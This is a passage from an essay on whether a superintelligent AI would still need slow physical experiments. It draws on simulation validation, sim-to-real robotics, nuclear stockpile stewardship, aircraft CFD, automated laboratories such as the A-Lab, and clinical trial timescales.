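In the same lecture, Hassabis proposed that non-quantum learning algorithms can efficiently discover and model any pattern that nature generates or contains. He gives his reasons in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). Cells, mountains and planetary orbits have lasted because their structure is stable, so he expects the processes that shaped them to have left patterns that a neural network can learn. Training the network takes a huge amount of computing, but the trained network can then narrow each new search to a few plausible answers.

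Protein folding fits this reasoning. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that even in a simplified model, finding the lowest-energy fold of an arbitrary chain is as hard as the routing and scheduling problems above. But the proteins in living things are not arbitrary, because organisms whose proteins failed to fold reliably would have left fewer descendants.

Taken literally, the conjecture is probably false. A phone encrypts messages by following a short set of rules, so its output has a pattern, but if the encryption is secure, no efficient algorithm can discover that pattern from the messages. Hassabis's reasoning does not apply to this output because the designers chose the rules to hide any pattern. His reasoning also gives little assurance about new machines and materials, which a superintelligent system might have most reason to simulate, because no long process of survival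 has shaped them.

Quantum physics may be another exception. *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* estimates that an ordinary computer would need 10^25 years to generate the lists of results that Google's quantum chips can produce. The essay does not count this against Hassabis, because a second run gives an unrelated list, leaving nothing for an AI to predict. A real exception would be a repeatable result that a quantum computer could calculate quickly and an ordinary computer typically could not, even after learning from examples. According to the essay, Google was the first to demonstrate such a result, in random quantum circuits. Nobody yet knows how common such results are outside the laboratory.

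The conjecture leaves out how much data an algorithm needs, which matters more for the experimental bottleneck than any of these exceptions. An algorithm can learn a pattern efficiently and still need a hundred thousand measured examples.

### Where the examples come from

In chemistry, slow calculations can supply the training examples. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, used them to train Skala, Microsoft's neural network for approximating the unknown part of F in density functional theory (DFT). The training set began with about 150,000 energy differences, mostly for small molecules, and has since grown to about 400,000. Skala became more accurate as the data grew, and the computation needed to use it still rises only as N³. titotal had warned that a model trained on DFT results would inherit DFT's errors, but acknowledged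 that someone might improve the approximation itself. Skala does this by learning from more accurate methods.

On a standard set of tests for compounds of the lighter and more common elements, Skala's weighted average error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole, better than the leading approximations of similar or somewhat higher cost. The goal is about 1. The difference matters because the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the energy barrier E that the molecules have to cross, roughly as

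e^(−E/RT),

where RT is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. An error of 1 in the barrier makes the predicted speed wrong by a factor of about five, and an error of 2.8 by a factor of more than 100. Luise and colleagues say that errors in current methods send too many candidate molecules to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail.

When even the slow calculations are too hard for ordinary computers, *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* suggests using quantum computers to generate training examples. An ordinary AI could then learn from these examples and make new predictions without a quantum computer.

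No comparable source of calculated examples exists yet for living cells. In 2012 Jonathan Karr and colleagues published a simulation of a whole bacterium with 525 genes, one of the simplest known. They used data from more than 900 papers. Simulating one cell division took about ten hours, roughly as long as the real bacterium takes to divide. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested several learned models that predict how changing the activity of one or two genes affects a cell's other genes. None did better than simple methods, such as adding up the separate effects of each change.

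Hassabis has wanted to build a virtual cell for more than twenty years. He hopes researchers will one day use it to explore ideas much faster than in a laboratory, with real cells needed only to confirm the results. He expects to start with a single chain of reactions, then perhaps model a yeast cell. Chemists can calculate training data for Skala because quantum mechanics gives reliable answers for small molecules, but biologists still have to collect most of their data from living cells.

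## How simulations are checked against the physical world

Some engineers already use simulation the way Hassabis hopes biologists will use a virtual cell. They build a model, make a prediction, measure what happens, correct the model, and record the range of conditions in which they trust it.

Suppose they want to know how far a truck travels after its driver brakes. In their model the distance is

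d = v²/(2μg),

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and μ is a number for the grip between tyres and road. They guess that μ is 0.8 and predict that the truck will stop in 12.3 metres from 50 kilometres per hour. On the test track it takes 14.0 metres. Lowering μ to 0.70 makes the model match.

A different correction would match the first test equally well. If the model keeps the original grip but assumes the brakes take an eighth of a second to engage, the truck also needs 14.0 metres to stop. The engineers can separate the two explanations by testing at 80 kilometres per hour, where the model predicts 36.0 metres with the lower grip and 34.2 with the delay. The truck takes 36.5 metres, so they keep the lower grip. This test is better evidence for the model than the first, because the engineers had not used its result to adjust the model.

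At 120 kilometres per hour, the model predicts that the truck will stop in 81 metres, but it takes 95 because its brakes overheat. The engineers now know they can trust the model up to about 80 kilometres per hour on a dry road. DeBardeleben recommends testing models this way under several sets of conditions and recording where they fail.

Each round of this loop takes as long as a physical test. Once the model is good enough, the engineers can run it as often as they like for conditions within its range.

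*The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Gayoung Lee, 2026) describes how engineers at Sandia National Laboratories used rockets to drive a prototype nuclear weapons transporter, loaded with mock weapons, head-on into a barrier. It was the second and last full-scale crash test. The engineers will use the data to build a simulation of many other crashes. They will presumably have better evidence for other frontal collisions than for a truck rolling down an embankment.

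### The sim-to-real gap

A robot that walks well in a simulator may fall over in a laboratory because the simulated floor was too even or the simulated motors responded too quickly. Roboticists call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. The term also covers predictions that are less accurate in the world than in the computer.

Training can widen the gap between simulation and reality, because a learning program tries a huge number of movements and keeps whatever scores well. If an error in the simulator gives the robot a small push that a real robot wouldn't get whenever its foot lands at a certain angle, the program will probably learn to land at that angle.

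One remedy, domain randomisation, is to train in many slightly different simulators. Before each attempt the computer picks the friction, weights and delays at random. The program then looks for the policy, or rule for choosing movements, that makes

the average of R(π, ξ) over all settings ξ

as large as possible, where π is the policy and R is its score. A policy that works only at one exact friction will fail in most of the simulators, so training weeds it out. The researchers hope that the real world lies somewhere within the range of settings.

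In 2018 OpenAI used simulations with randomised settings to teach a robot hand to turn a block to chosen positions. The program practised for about 100 simulated years, which took 50 hours on 6,144 processor cores, about 17,500 times faster than real time. The real hand then reached a median of 13 positions in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck. The median was zero for a program trained without randomisation. That program had needed only about three years of practice to master its own simulator, so randomisation multiplied the practice by about thirty. OpenAI centred many of the randomised ranges on values from calibrating the simulated hand.

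A year later the company trained the hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, and widened the ranges automatically whenever the program could handle the current ones. Training took about 13,000 simulated years. An ordinary algorithm chose which face to turn, and the neural network moved the fingers. The hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble needed 15 turns to undo, and in 20% when it needed 26.

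Another remedy is to measure the gap and add it to the simulator:

next state = simulator's prediction + learned correction.

In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues described using real flights to correct the simulator for a racing drone called Swift. After training Swift in simulation, they flew it on a real track while a motion-capture system recorded its true position. They used these flights to fit one correction for errors in the drone's estimate of its own position and another for forces the simulator got wrong. They added both to the simulator and trained Swift further. The main training ran for 100 million simulated steps and took 50 minutes on one desktop computer.

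Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week. A little real flying seems to have helped Swift cope with the differences between simulation and reality, much as random variation did for the hand, though a drone in the air is far easier to simulate than fingers touching a cube in several places at once. Kaufmann and colleagues warned that Swift could fail if its surroundings looked different from those it had trained for.

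### Humanoids and learned world models

Real-world practice is expensive for a humanoid robot because falls can damage it. In 2025 Tairan He and colleagues trained a neural network in simulation to make a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, copy athletes' jumps and kicks. They recorded the real robot attempting the same movements, then trained a second network to adjust the commands in the simulator so that the simulated robot moved as the real one had. After the first network trained further in the adjusted simulator, the real robot followed the athletes' movements more closely.

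The recordings were hard to get because motors overheated and two robots were damaged. The team could not collect enough real data to correct all 23 joints, and more computing would not have solved this problem. The team therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, where the simulator was especially poor.

Ordinary walking is easier. In December 2025 Younggyo Seo and colleagues took just 15 minutes to train humanoids to walk, using a single consumer graphics card. Thousands of simulated robots practised at once with randomised settings, and the resulting policies worked on real robots.

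In these projects, people had programmed the simulators with the laws of mechanics. Researchers can also build a learned world model by training a neural network on recordings to predict what will follow each action. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. Arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of this data used the model to compare possible movements before making one. They picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. In 2026, Nvidia researchers trained DreamDojo on 44,000 hours of first-person video of people, then on a small amount of data from the robot they wanted to simulate.

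People had already recorded most of the data these models needed, so the ratio of video to robot data gives some support to doubts about the experimental bottleneck. But the hours on real robots supplied information that the million hours of video could not, because video shows how a cup moves but not how hard the hand gripped it.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind researchers used the company's Veo video generator as a world model to test robots rather than train them. Veo predicted how eight versions of a robot control system would do at five tasks. More than 1,600 trials on real robots showed that it was good at predicting which versions would do better. The researchers can now use Veo to compare later versions much more cheaply, as long as the robots do nothing that the trials didn't cover.

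### Nuclear weapons without explosions

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. It has ruled out such tests and has relied on simulation for decades. The *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) sets out how the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the weapons, intends to maintain them without underground explosions.

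A nuclear weapon's first stage uses ordinary explosives to squeeze plutonium until a chain reaction starts. Scientists are not allowed to run the whole sequence, so they study parts of it separately. *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a GAO audit for Congress, describes the experiments. In a hydrodynamic experiment, scientists shock a substitute material, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, until it flows like a liquid. In a subcritical experiment, they compress real plutonium with explosives but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. They also use lasers and other large machines in the laboratory to produce the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion.

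Computer programs combine the parts into a prediction for the whole weapon. Scientists check the programs against the new experiments and records of old explosions. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports more than 2,000 nuclear explosions worldwide, over half of them American.

These records are valuable partly because other countries have fewer. President Trump has threatened to resume nuclear testing in response to alleged small Chinese and Russian tests, which nobody has independently confirmed. Experts told Losey (2025), in *Experts*, that if the US resumed testing, other countries would test too and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. They are assuming that a country with good computers but few test records can still learn a lot from explosions. The government's budget request for fiscal 2027 had no separate item for testing, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning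 Briefing* (2026).

Simulation has replaced one very informative kind of experiment, the test explosion, with many less informative ones, and the change has required a great deal of other equipment. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory runs the weapons programs on El Capitan, a supercomputer that can do more than 1.7 billion billion calculations per second. The laboratories' main experimental facilities were 20 years old on average in 2022. GAO counts 46 investments that the agency wants to make in new or existing facilities over 20 years, some of them for its other missions.

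It is hard to judge how well simulations have replaced nuclear test explosions, because nobody has exploded a weapon to check. The government keeps the moratorium because it judges that it can assure the weapons' safety and effectiveness without explosions. Experts trust the simulations with a great deal at stake, but their trust is weaker evidence than a series of correct predictions would be.

A weapon can also become less like the ones tested without being redesigned, because plutonium decays and damages its own structure. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study*, a recent government study found that this is not affecting existing weapons. The campaign group is more worried about new designs, which cannot be tested under the moratorium. It argues that they might reduce confidence in the stockpile or push the government to resume explosive testing.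 The group opposes the new weapons anyway, but its technical point is sound, because records of old explosions are most useful for predicting the behavior of weapons that closely resemble the ones exploded.

### From 77 wings to 11

Aircraft makers eventually fly what they simulate, so their record is easier to judge. They use computational fluid dynamics (CFD) to calculate how air moves around an aircraft. Boeing designed the 767 around 1980 and the 787 about 25 years later. *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008), a set of slides by one of Boeing's chief engineers, reports that the company tested 77 wings for the 767 and 11 for the 787.

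Other sources give different counts. *Boeing Catches a Lift with High Performance Computing* (Council on Competitiveness, 2009) quotes Ball as saying that the company needed about 77 wings for the 767 and only seven for recent models such as the 787. Boeing (2003) reported more than 50 for the 767 and expected to test no more than a dozen for the new aircraft. On any of these figures, the number of wings tested in the wind tunnel fell by at least three-quarters, even though the 787's wing used new composite materials.

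Wind-tunnel testing as a whole fell by only about half, according to Ball. Besides comparing wing designs, Boeing needed low-speed tests with many settings of the flaps and other surfaces that help an aircraft take off and land. Engineers also used some of their computing power to study more questions rather than to replace tests. They could handle six or seven load cases (combinations of forces that the structure must withstand) for the 707, but were simulating thousands by 2009.

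Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) is least reliable near the limits of flight. A slow aircraft with its flaps out gets more lift by raising its nose, until the air stops following the wing and the lift drops. NASA has been trying to predict the maximum lift to within 5%. *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) summarises a workshop that reviewed the effort. The specialists agreed that a newer method, which calculates the larger eddies directly, had made substantial progress on realistic aircraft shapes. At lower nose angles, though, it often did worse than the older method, and no method reliably predicted where the air would separate from the flaps.

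The specialists also pointed out that nobody had yet used the newer method to make a prediction for a representative shape that researchers had not already used to check their programs. Teams around the world had spent a year working together on the same shape, so their agreement was not a blind test. The teams were like the truck engineers who have matched the first braking distance but have not yet driven at another speed. Some at the workshop thought that simulation was still very far from replacing the flight tests that regulators require, because manufacturers still encounter unexpected aerodynamic behavior in flight.

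Rich Wahls, a NASA aerodynamicist, says in Aerospace America's *Collaboration Key to Advancing High-Confidence Design Analysis Tools* (2025) that computing has reduced the number of physical models engineers need, but is not mature enough to eliminate wind tunnels. In the early 2000s he helped organise a workshop where experts simulated the drag of the same standard airliner, and he recalls that their answers were "all over the map".

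A tunnel is itself an imperfect stand-in for the sky. Air flows around a small model as it does around a full-size aircraft only if certain ratios match, and one of these is the Reynolds number,

Re = ρvL/η,

where ρ is the density of the gas, v its speed, L the length of the aircraft and η the viscosity of the gas. At the same speed in the same air, a model at one-twentieth scale has one-twentieth of the right value. NASA's National Transonic Facility makes up the difference by cooling and compressing nitrogen, which makes the gas denser and less viscous. So engineers have to relate the simulation to the tunnel and the tunnel to the aircraft, and both steps can introduce errors. The workshop's specialists noted that simulating a model inside a tunnel, with its walls, is harder than simulating it in open air.

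### How far one set of measurements goes

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks believers in the Singularity have drawn the wrong lesson from chess. Chess programs became far better than any person, and the strongest learned by playing against themselves, which was possible because the rules of chess are a complete simulation of the game. Nobody has a complete set of rules for a liver or a factory. Lee writes that "gathering data is an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation".

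All the cases above support Lee's view that a superintelligent system would need outside data. The drone needed real flights, the weapons programs rely on data from past explosions, and Boeing drew on lessons from its earlier aircraft. But a system might not have to keep collecting data at the same rate. Two crashes may let Sandia's engineers study thousands, and V-JEPA 2 needed its 62 hours of robot recordings only once. Another reader agreed with Lee about the need for outside data, but expected a superintelligent system to build much better simulations than people do from the same data. That reader thought the two of them disagreed mainly about how much better the simulations would be.

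Whether a superintelligent system needs physical experiments depends on how far a model stays reliable outside the conditions in which it was checked. Boeing's engineers could skip most of their wing tests because they already understood the flow around a wing at cruising speed. An aircraft about to stall and a warhead of a new design are further from what designers have measured, so in those cases they have kept using wind tunnels or had to accept less confidence.

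Good theory can make a model accurate beyond the conditions in which it was tested. The engineers fitted the braking formula at 50 kilometres per hour, and it still worked at 80 because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. It failed at 120 because they had left out heat. If they had thought of heat, they could have tested the brake material on a bench and added the result to the model, without driving the truck at that speed. A superintelligent system would probably be much better at anticipating such effects. It could then replace many tests of whole machines with quicker tests of their parts, and it would need to test whole machines mainly to find effects it had not thought of.

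Searching through many designs can make a simulator's errors matter more. Suppose a simulator scores 100 equally good designs, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of s. On average, the highest score will be too high by about 2.5s, or about 3.9s with 10,000 designs. The more designs a system compares, the more likely it is that the winner ranks first because of a simulator error, as with the robot that learned to use the free push from the floor.

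A few physical tests of the leading designs would expose most such mistakes. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI systems propose 10,000 compositions, simulation cuts them to 40, and the programme chooses six for the laboratory to make, though the instrument schedule has room for only two. If one of these works, the search ends after one round. Otherwise, researchers can use the measurements to correct the simulator before a second round.

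That helps only where someone already has enough measurements to build the simulator. The Understanding AI reader who picked out Lee's sentence agreed with him and added that the necessary data do not yet exist for most future AI systems. V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video that people had filmed for other reasons. Nobody has such a reason to record what happens inside a new kind of reactor or a patient's liver, so the first measurements would have to come from experiments.

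## How fast physical experiments can be made

Most laboratory experiments have six parts. Researchers design the experiment, obtain the materials, prepare the samples, wait for a process such as a chemical reaction or cell growth, measure the outcome and analyse the data. A faster thinker can shorten some of these parts a great deal and others hardly at all.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 directed an automated laboratory belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to make proteins cheaply without living cells, by mixing DNA with the contents of broken-open bacteria and a range of other chemicals. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, explain who or what did each part:

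| Part | In the protein project | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | GPT-5 chose the mixtures | Faster thinking |
| Materials | Staff made the bacterial extract and bought chemicals | Money, and stocks kept ready |
| Preparation | Staff loaded the machines, and robots filled tiny wells in plastic plates | Robots |
| The process | The mixtures usually sat at 30°C for 20 hours | Only a change to the process |
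| Measurement | An instrument recorded how brightly each well glowed, since the test protein is fluorescent | Faster instruments |
| Analysis | GPT-5 looked for patterns and planned the next round | Faster thinking |

GPT-5 ran six rounds of experiments in six months and tested about 36,000 mixtures. The cheapest mixture made a gram of protein for $422, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

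Six 20-hour incubations take five days in total. The true total was higher, because the laboratory probably did not incubate all the plates in a round together, and at busy times it left some in for up to 30 hours. If it had incubated each round's plates together and every other step had been instant, the project could have finished about 36 times as fast. The staff incubated some plates for only six hours, with shaking, so even 20 hours was not a strict minimum.

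Human work between rounds presumably took up much of the remaining time. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' instructions, bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved both the DNA and the bacterial extract halfway through. The last three rounds took two months. Performance jumped in the first of those three, but GPT-5 had just received internet access and the paper describing the previous record, and the better DNA and extract were introduced at the same time. This makes it hard to tell how much of the jump came from GPT-5's reasoning.

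Giving a robot its instructions can be slow too. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) describes AutoLabs, the laboratory's AI system that turns a scientist's goals into robot commands. R&D World reports that the physical robot fully carried out two of the five test experiments. According to DeepTech深科技 (2026), a team in Toronto has gone further with an AI that built its own computer model of a laboratory and then completed a real chemistry experiment.

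Projects that need several laboratories lose more time coordinating them. Shin, Souza and colleagues (2025) say in *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* that a search for one new material may involve more than ten facilities and months of manual coordination. Better planning could save most of that time.

### How long the waits are

The process itself often takes a minimum time that nobody knows how to shorten. The waits below range from hours to more than a decade. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders, which is the source of one of them. Others come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group; EUCAST, which sets European standards for testing antibiotics; and the US National Toxicology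 Program, which tests chemicals on rodents. The American Federation for Aging Research supports TAME, a proposed trial of whether the diabetes drug metformin delays the diseases of old age. CERN runs the Large Hadron Collider.

| Experiment | Typical latency | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Heating powders to make a compound | 4 hours, plus cooling | Szymanski and colleagues |
| Testing whether an antibiotic stops bacteria | 16 to 20 hours | EUCAST |
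| Making protein without cells | 20 hours | Smith and colleagues |
| Manufacturing a new chip in order to test it | About 12 weeks, or up to 20 for advanced chips | Semiconductor Industry Association |
| Looking for cancer in rats given a chemical | 2 years | National Toxicology Program |
| Testing whether metformin delays diseases of ageing | 6 years | American Federation for Aging Research |
| Taking a new drug through its trials | Can be 10 years | Tomašev and colleagues |
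| Building the Large Hadron Collider | 14 years from approval to first beam | CERN |

These waits have different causes. A finished chip can run a test in millionths of a second, but making it takes twelve weeks because the silicon has to go through hundreds of steps in a factory. Protons in the collider also take almost no time to collide. A superintelligent system that was good at building things could shorten both waits, but it would have much less influence over how fast a rat ages.

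Researchers can sometimes speed up the process itself. Chip makers want to know whether a chip will last for years, so they run it hot. The ageing speeds up by a factor of roughly

e^((E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)),

where E is the energy barrier of the chemical change that causes the fault, k is Boltzmann's constant, and T₁ and T₂ are the normal and raised temperatures in kelvin. For a typical barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip ages 78 times as fast at 125°C as at 55°C, so a six-week test of 1,000 hours represents almost nine years. But if the fault that matters has half that barrier, the factor is only about nine, and the same test represents one year. The engineers have to know how the chip will fail before they can tell how long they have tested it for.

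Living things allow much less of this. A gut bacterium that thrives at 37°C dies at 70.

### More people, smaller samples

Running experiments in parallel normally raises throughput without changing latency, as with the baker's extra ovens. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a 2026 review, describes an automated line that can make and test an estimated 216 thin-film devices, such as experimental solar cells, in a working day.

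Medical trials that count rare events are an exception, because extra people can replace extra years. The expected number of events is about

people × yearly risk × years.

If 2% of patients have a heart attack each year, and researchers need 600 heart attacks to compare two drugs, they can follow 10,000 patients for three years or 30,000 for one. Pfizer and BioNTech also used a large group to get results sooner when they tested their Covid-19 vaccine. They began giving about 43,000 people either the vaccine or a placebo in late July 2020. By mid-November, 170 had fallen ill with Covid-19, only eight of them in the vaccinated group. The trial had shown in under four months that the vaccine protected people against the disease, but nobody had been in it long enough to show how long protection lasted. Protection against infection turned out to weaken within months.

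Clinical trials may also have too few volunteers. Tomašev and colleagues point out that trials already struggle to recruit, and that AI could make this worse by designing treatments for ever narrower groups of patients, leaving fewer eligible people for each trial.

Another danger is that robots can repeat one mistake many times. In the protein project, GPT-5 once made a unit conversion error, so the robots filled every well of a plate with only two sugars, and the plate produced no protein. Such errors were rare. Smith and colleagues checked 480 plates across the six rounds and found serious errors in only two.

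Smaller experiments use less material, and many more fit into one machine. Ginkgo's robots worked with 20 microlitres at a time, less than half a drop of water. But the reaction needs oxygen, which reaches the liquid less easily in a narrow well than in a tube. The mixture that proved cheapest in tubes made 3.04 grams of protein per litre there, but only 0.29 in the smallest wells, the least of the six finalists. The mixture that made the most protein in those wells came second to last in tubes, so choosing it from small-well tests alone would have missed the record. The team avoided this by retesting a varied selection of promising mixtures in larger containers, partly by hand.

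### When an early sign misleads

Researchers can also measure something that changes early, which doctors call a surrogate endpoint, instead of waiting for the outcome they care about. This method has worked for HIV drugs. Since the late 1990s, American regulators have accepted the amount of virus in the blood, measured after months of treatment, as evidence that a drug works, so companies do not have to wait for patients to develop AIDS or die.

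The best-known failure of an early sign comes from heart medicine. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. It included only patients whose extra beats had declined on treatment, so by the early sign the drugs worked for every participant. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

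The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, but they apparently also set off more dangerous rhythms in some patients. An early sign is reliable only if the treatment affects the outcome mainly through that sign. Doctors had plenty of data showing that extra heartbeats predicted death well in untreated patients, but they could not learn from those data what else the drugs did.

Ageing research needs early signs more than almost any other field. Chemical marks on DNA change with age, and "epigenetic clocks" use them to estimate how fast someone is ageing. If a lower reading reliably meant a longer life, a trial could take months instead of decades. Researchers would first need long trials to find out whether treatments that lower the reading also lengthen life, and a new kind of drug might still break the link, as the heart drugs did. A superintelligent system that understood why the marks change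 could better guess when to trust the clocks.

### The Human Genome Project

The last way around a floor is to build a better instrument, as researchers did during the Human Genome Project. The project began in 1990 and ended in April 2003, after spending about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. As the companion to If Anyone Builds It says, it finished ahead of its 15-year schedule and under budget. The burst of mapping came earlier than the final two years given in the companion. Full-scale sequencing began in March 1999, and by June 2000 the teams had a draft covering about 90% of the genome.

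Much of the Human Genome Project's speedup came from new machines. The older ones separated pieces of DNA in slabs of gel that technicians had to pour and load by hand. The new ones drew the DNA through thin glass tubes and could run day and night with little attention. Competition from a private company, Celera, also gave the public teams a reason to hurry. Reading a piece of DNA takes hours, so most of the project's 13 years was spent on things that people could improve. In 2022 a team led from Stanford reported sequencing a patient's genome in about five hours, although it had the project's finished sequence to work from.

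But about 8% of the genome, much of it long repetitive stretches, was still missing in 2003. The fast machines read short pieces, and nobody could tell where the identical ones belonged. Researchers filled the gaps in 2022 with instruments that read much longer pieces.

A new instrument can also have a fault that its builders do not notice. NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 with a main mirror of the wrong shape, because a lens in the device that guided the polishing was 1.3 millimetres out of place. Simpler tests had shown signs of the fault, but the builders trusted the more advanced device. Astronauts did not fit corrective optics until December 1993.

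### The A-Lab's disputed compounds

In 2023 the A-Lab became famous for making new materials quickly. Its builders gave it a list of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Software trained on published recipes suggested up to five ways to make each one. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces and took X-ray measurements. Other software used the measurements to identify what had formed. If no recipe produced a sample that was more than half the desired compound, another program used the failures to suggest further recipes.

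The A-Lab tried 353 recipes for 58 target compounds in 17 days, or about 21 recipes a day and six per target. Szymanski and colleagues originally reported that it had made 41 new compounds.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that none of the claimed materials was new. Their main objection was that the calculations gave each element its own positions in the crystal. In real materials, two elements often share the same positions at random, and chemists may have known the shared version for years. They thought this applied to about two-thirds of the claimed successes. They also found that software could not yet interpret the X-ray patterns reliably without help.

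Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later explained in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily to science. They rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand, outside reviewers assessed the result, and the count fell to 36 out of 57. Results for four other compounds were inconclusive, and they removed one because it had been in the software's training data.

The A-Lab still made 63% of its target materials at the first attempt, largely without human help. Thirty of the 36 successes came from recipes based on earlier literature, so only six depended on what the A-Lab learned from its own failures. People chose the targets and checked the results. They also reground some of the failed samples and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two more of the targets.

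The claim of dozens of discoveries in 17 days was mistaken, although the 2026 review of self-driving laboratories still repeats the figure of 41 new compounds. Juelsholt, in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found a similar mistake in Microsoft's work on MatterGen, an AI system that proposes materials. Chemists made one of its supposedly novel compounds, which contains tantalum, chromium and oxygen, but the two metals shared positions in the crystal and the material was already known.

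The A-Lab's robots made samples faster than its analysis could reliably identify them, and a better reasoner could improve that analysis. Leeman and colleagues found these errors by comparing the lab's published X-ray patterns with known materials, without running the furnaces again. But the four inconclusive compounds cannot be identified from X-ray patterns alone, so somebody would have to measure them in another way.

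The A-Lab has since become faster and now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). That probably refers to throughput, since Shin and colleagues put the A-Lab's advantage at 50 to 100 times as many samples per day. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the work can stop until a graduate student logs in remotely, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem. People also set the direction of the research.

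### Automated laboratories in late 2026

Newer systems make more of the decisions between rounds. Google Research (2026) published its plans for autonomous laboratories in October. 张梦然 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that Google's AI agents design molecules, test them with a liquid-handling robot, and use the results to change the next round of designs. The software tracks the state of the bench, including the liquid in each well and the number of pipette tips left, and checks every plan against it before the robot moves.

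In one search, involving the muscle protein myoglobin, the system identified a molecule as an improvement, but control samples showed that it did not recognise its target. The system revised its design rules, and the next round went better. Running the first round faster would not have removed the need for a second, because the first had given a false answer. Scientists still review the designs, check the plans and supervise the robot, and Google calls the system a research prototype.

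Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes Eve, a robot scientist in Sweden that studies baker's yeast. Its software starts from published research on the yeast's genes and metabolism, picks out open questions, recommends experiments and updates its knowledge from the results. Eve originally searched for drugs, and the researchers have now added large language models and automated logical reasoning.

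Yeast, powders and protein mixtures suit robots because one sample is much like the next. DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help most in such cases, where people can standardise samples, procedures and instruments. He expects them to help less in fields that rely on unique observations, expeditions or very large facilities.

### Whether access to instruments stays scarce

DeBardeleben argues more broadly that abundant reasoning makes instruments scarcer by comparison, because it produces more ideas to test without adding beam time. He raises the serious objection that capable AI should also make it easier to choose which experiments to run and to judge what the results support, since these are forms of reasoning too. He replies that a model cannot use a measurement nobody has made. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, draws a similar contrast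 with mathematics. A computer can check a mathematical construction at almost no cost, often as soon as it has produced one, whereas a biomedical test is slow and expensive and may settle only part of the question.

Both arguments are right that a superintelligent system would still need measurements, but a shortage of instruments is easier to fix than a slow process. Suppose 40 samples each need a day on a machine. Testing them all takes 40 days with one machine but only four with ten. A rich and capable system could buy furnaces and plate readers, and perhaps design robots to build them, but it could not quickly get a second Large Hadron Collider. Tomašev and colleagues add that some experiments depend on materials with few suppliers, such as the rare-earth elements in powerful magnets.

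People also plan experiments more carefully when they can run only a few. *If Anyone Builds It* compares software with space probes. Programmers can test a change in minutes, so they try things and fix whatever breaks. Engineers get one chance with a probe, so they plan for years, pack in as many experiments as they can, and include general-purpose equipment they can control from Earth to test ideas that come up after launch. A superintelligent system with little instrument time could plan just as carefully but much faster.

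Even careful planning can fail when every plan rests on the same assumption. DeBardeleben warns that an efficient AI system might use all its instrument time refining a mistaken theory, even if each experiment looks sensible on its own. He recommends reserving some of that time for experiments that could prove the whole programme wrong.

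## Whether new technology can work without trial and error

Experiments show whether a particular device does its job, as well as how nature works. An engineer can know every law that applies to a machine and still build one that fails. According to Luu's *Why hardware development is hard*, when a large ship sinks because of a fundamental flaw, its builders lose half a year of work and tens of millions of dollars. When a modern processor's architecture has a fundamental flaw, its designers lose five years and hundreds of millions of dollars.

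Chip designers know exactly what rules their circuits follow, and they simulate the circuits at length before a factory makes anything. Yet in a 2024 survey by the Wilson Research Group for Siemens, which sells chip-design software, only 14% of projects produced a chip ready for production at the first attempt. Logic mistakes were the most common cause of failure. A superintelligent system could avoid many of these mistakes, because more careful reasoning can find them without new facts. It would have more trouble with failures that depend on something nobody has measured.

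### Practice and knowing the rules

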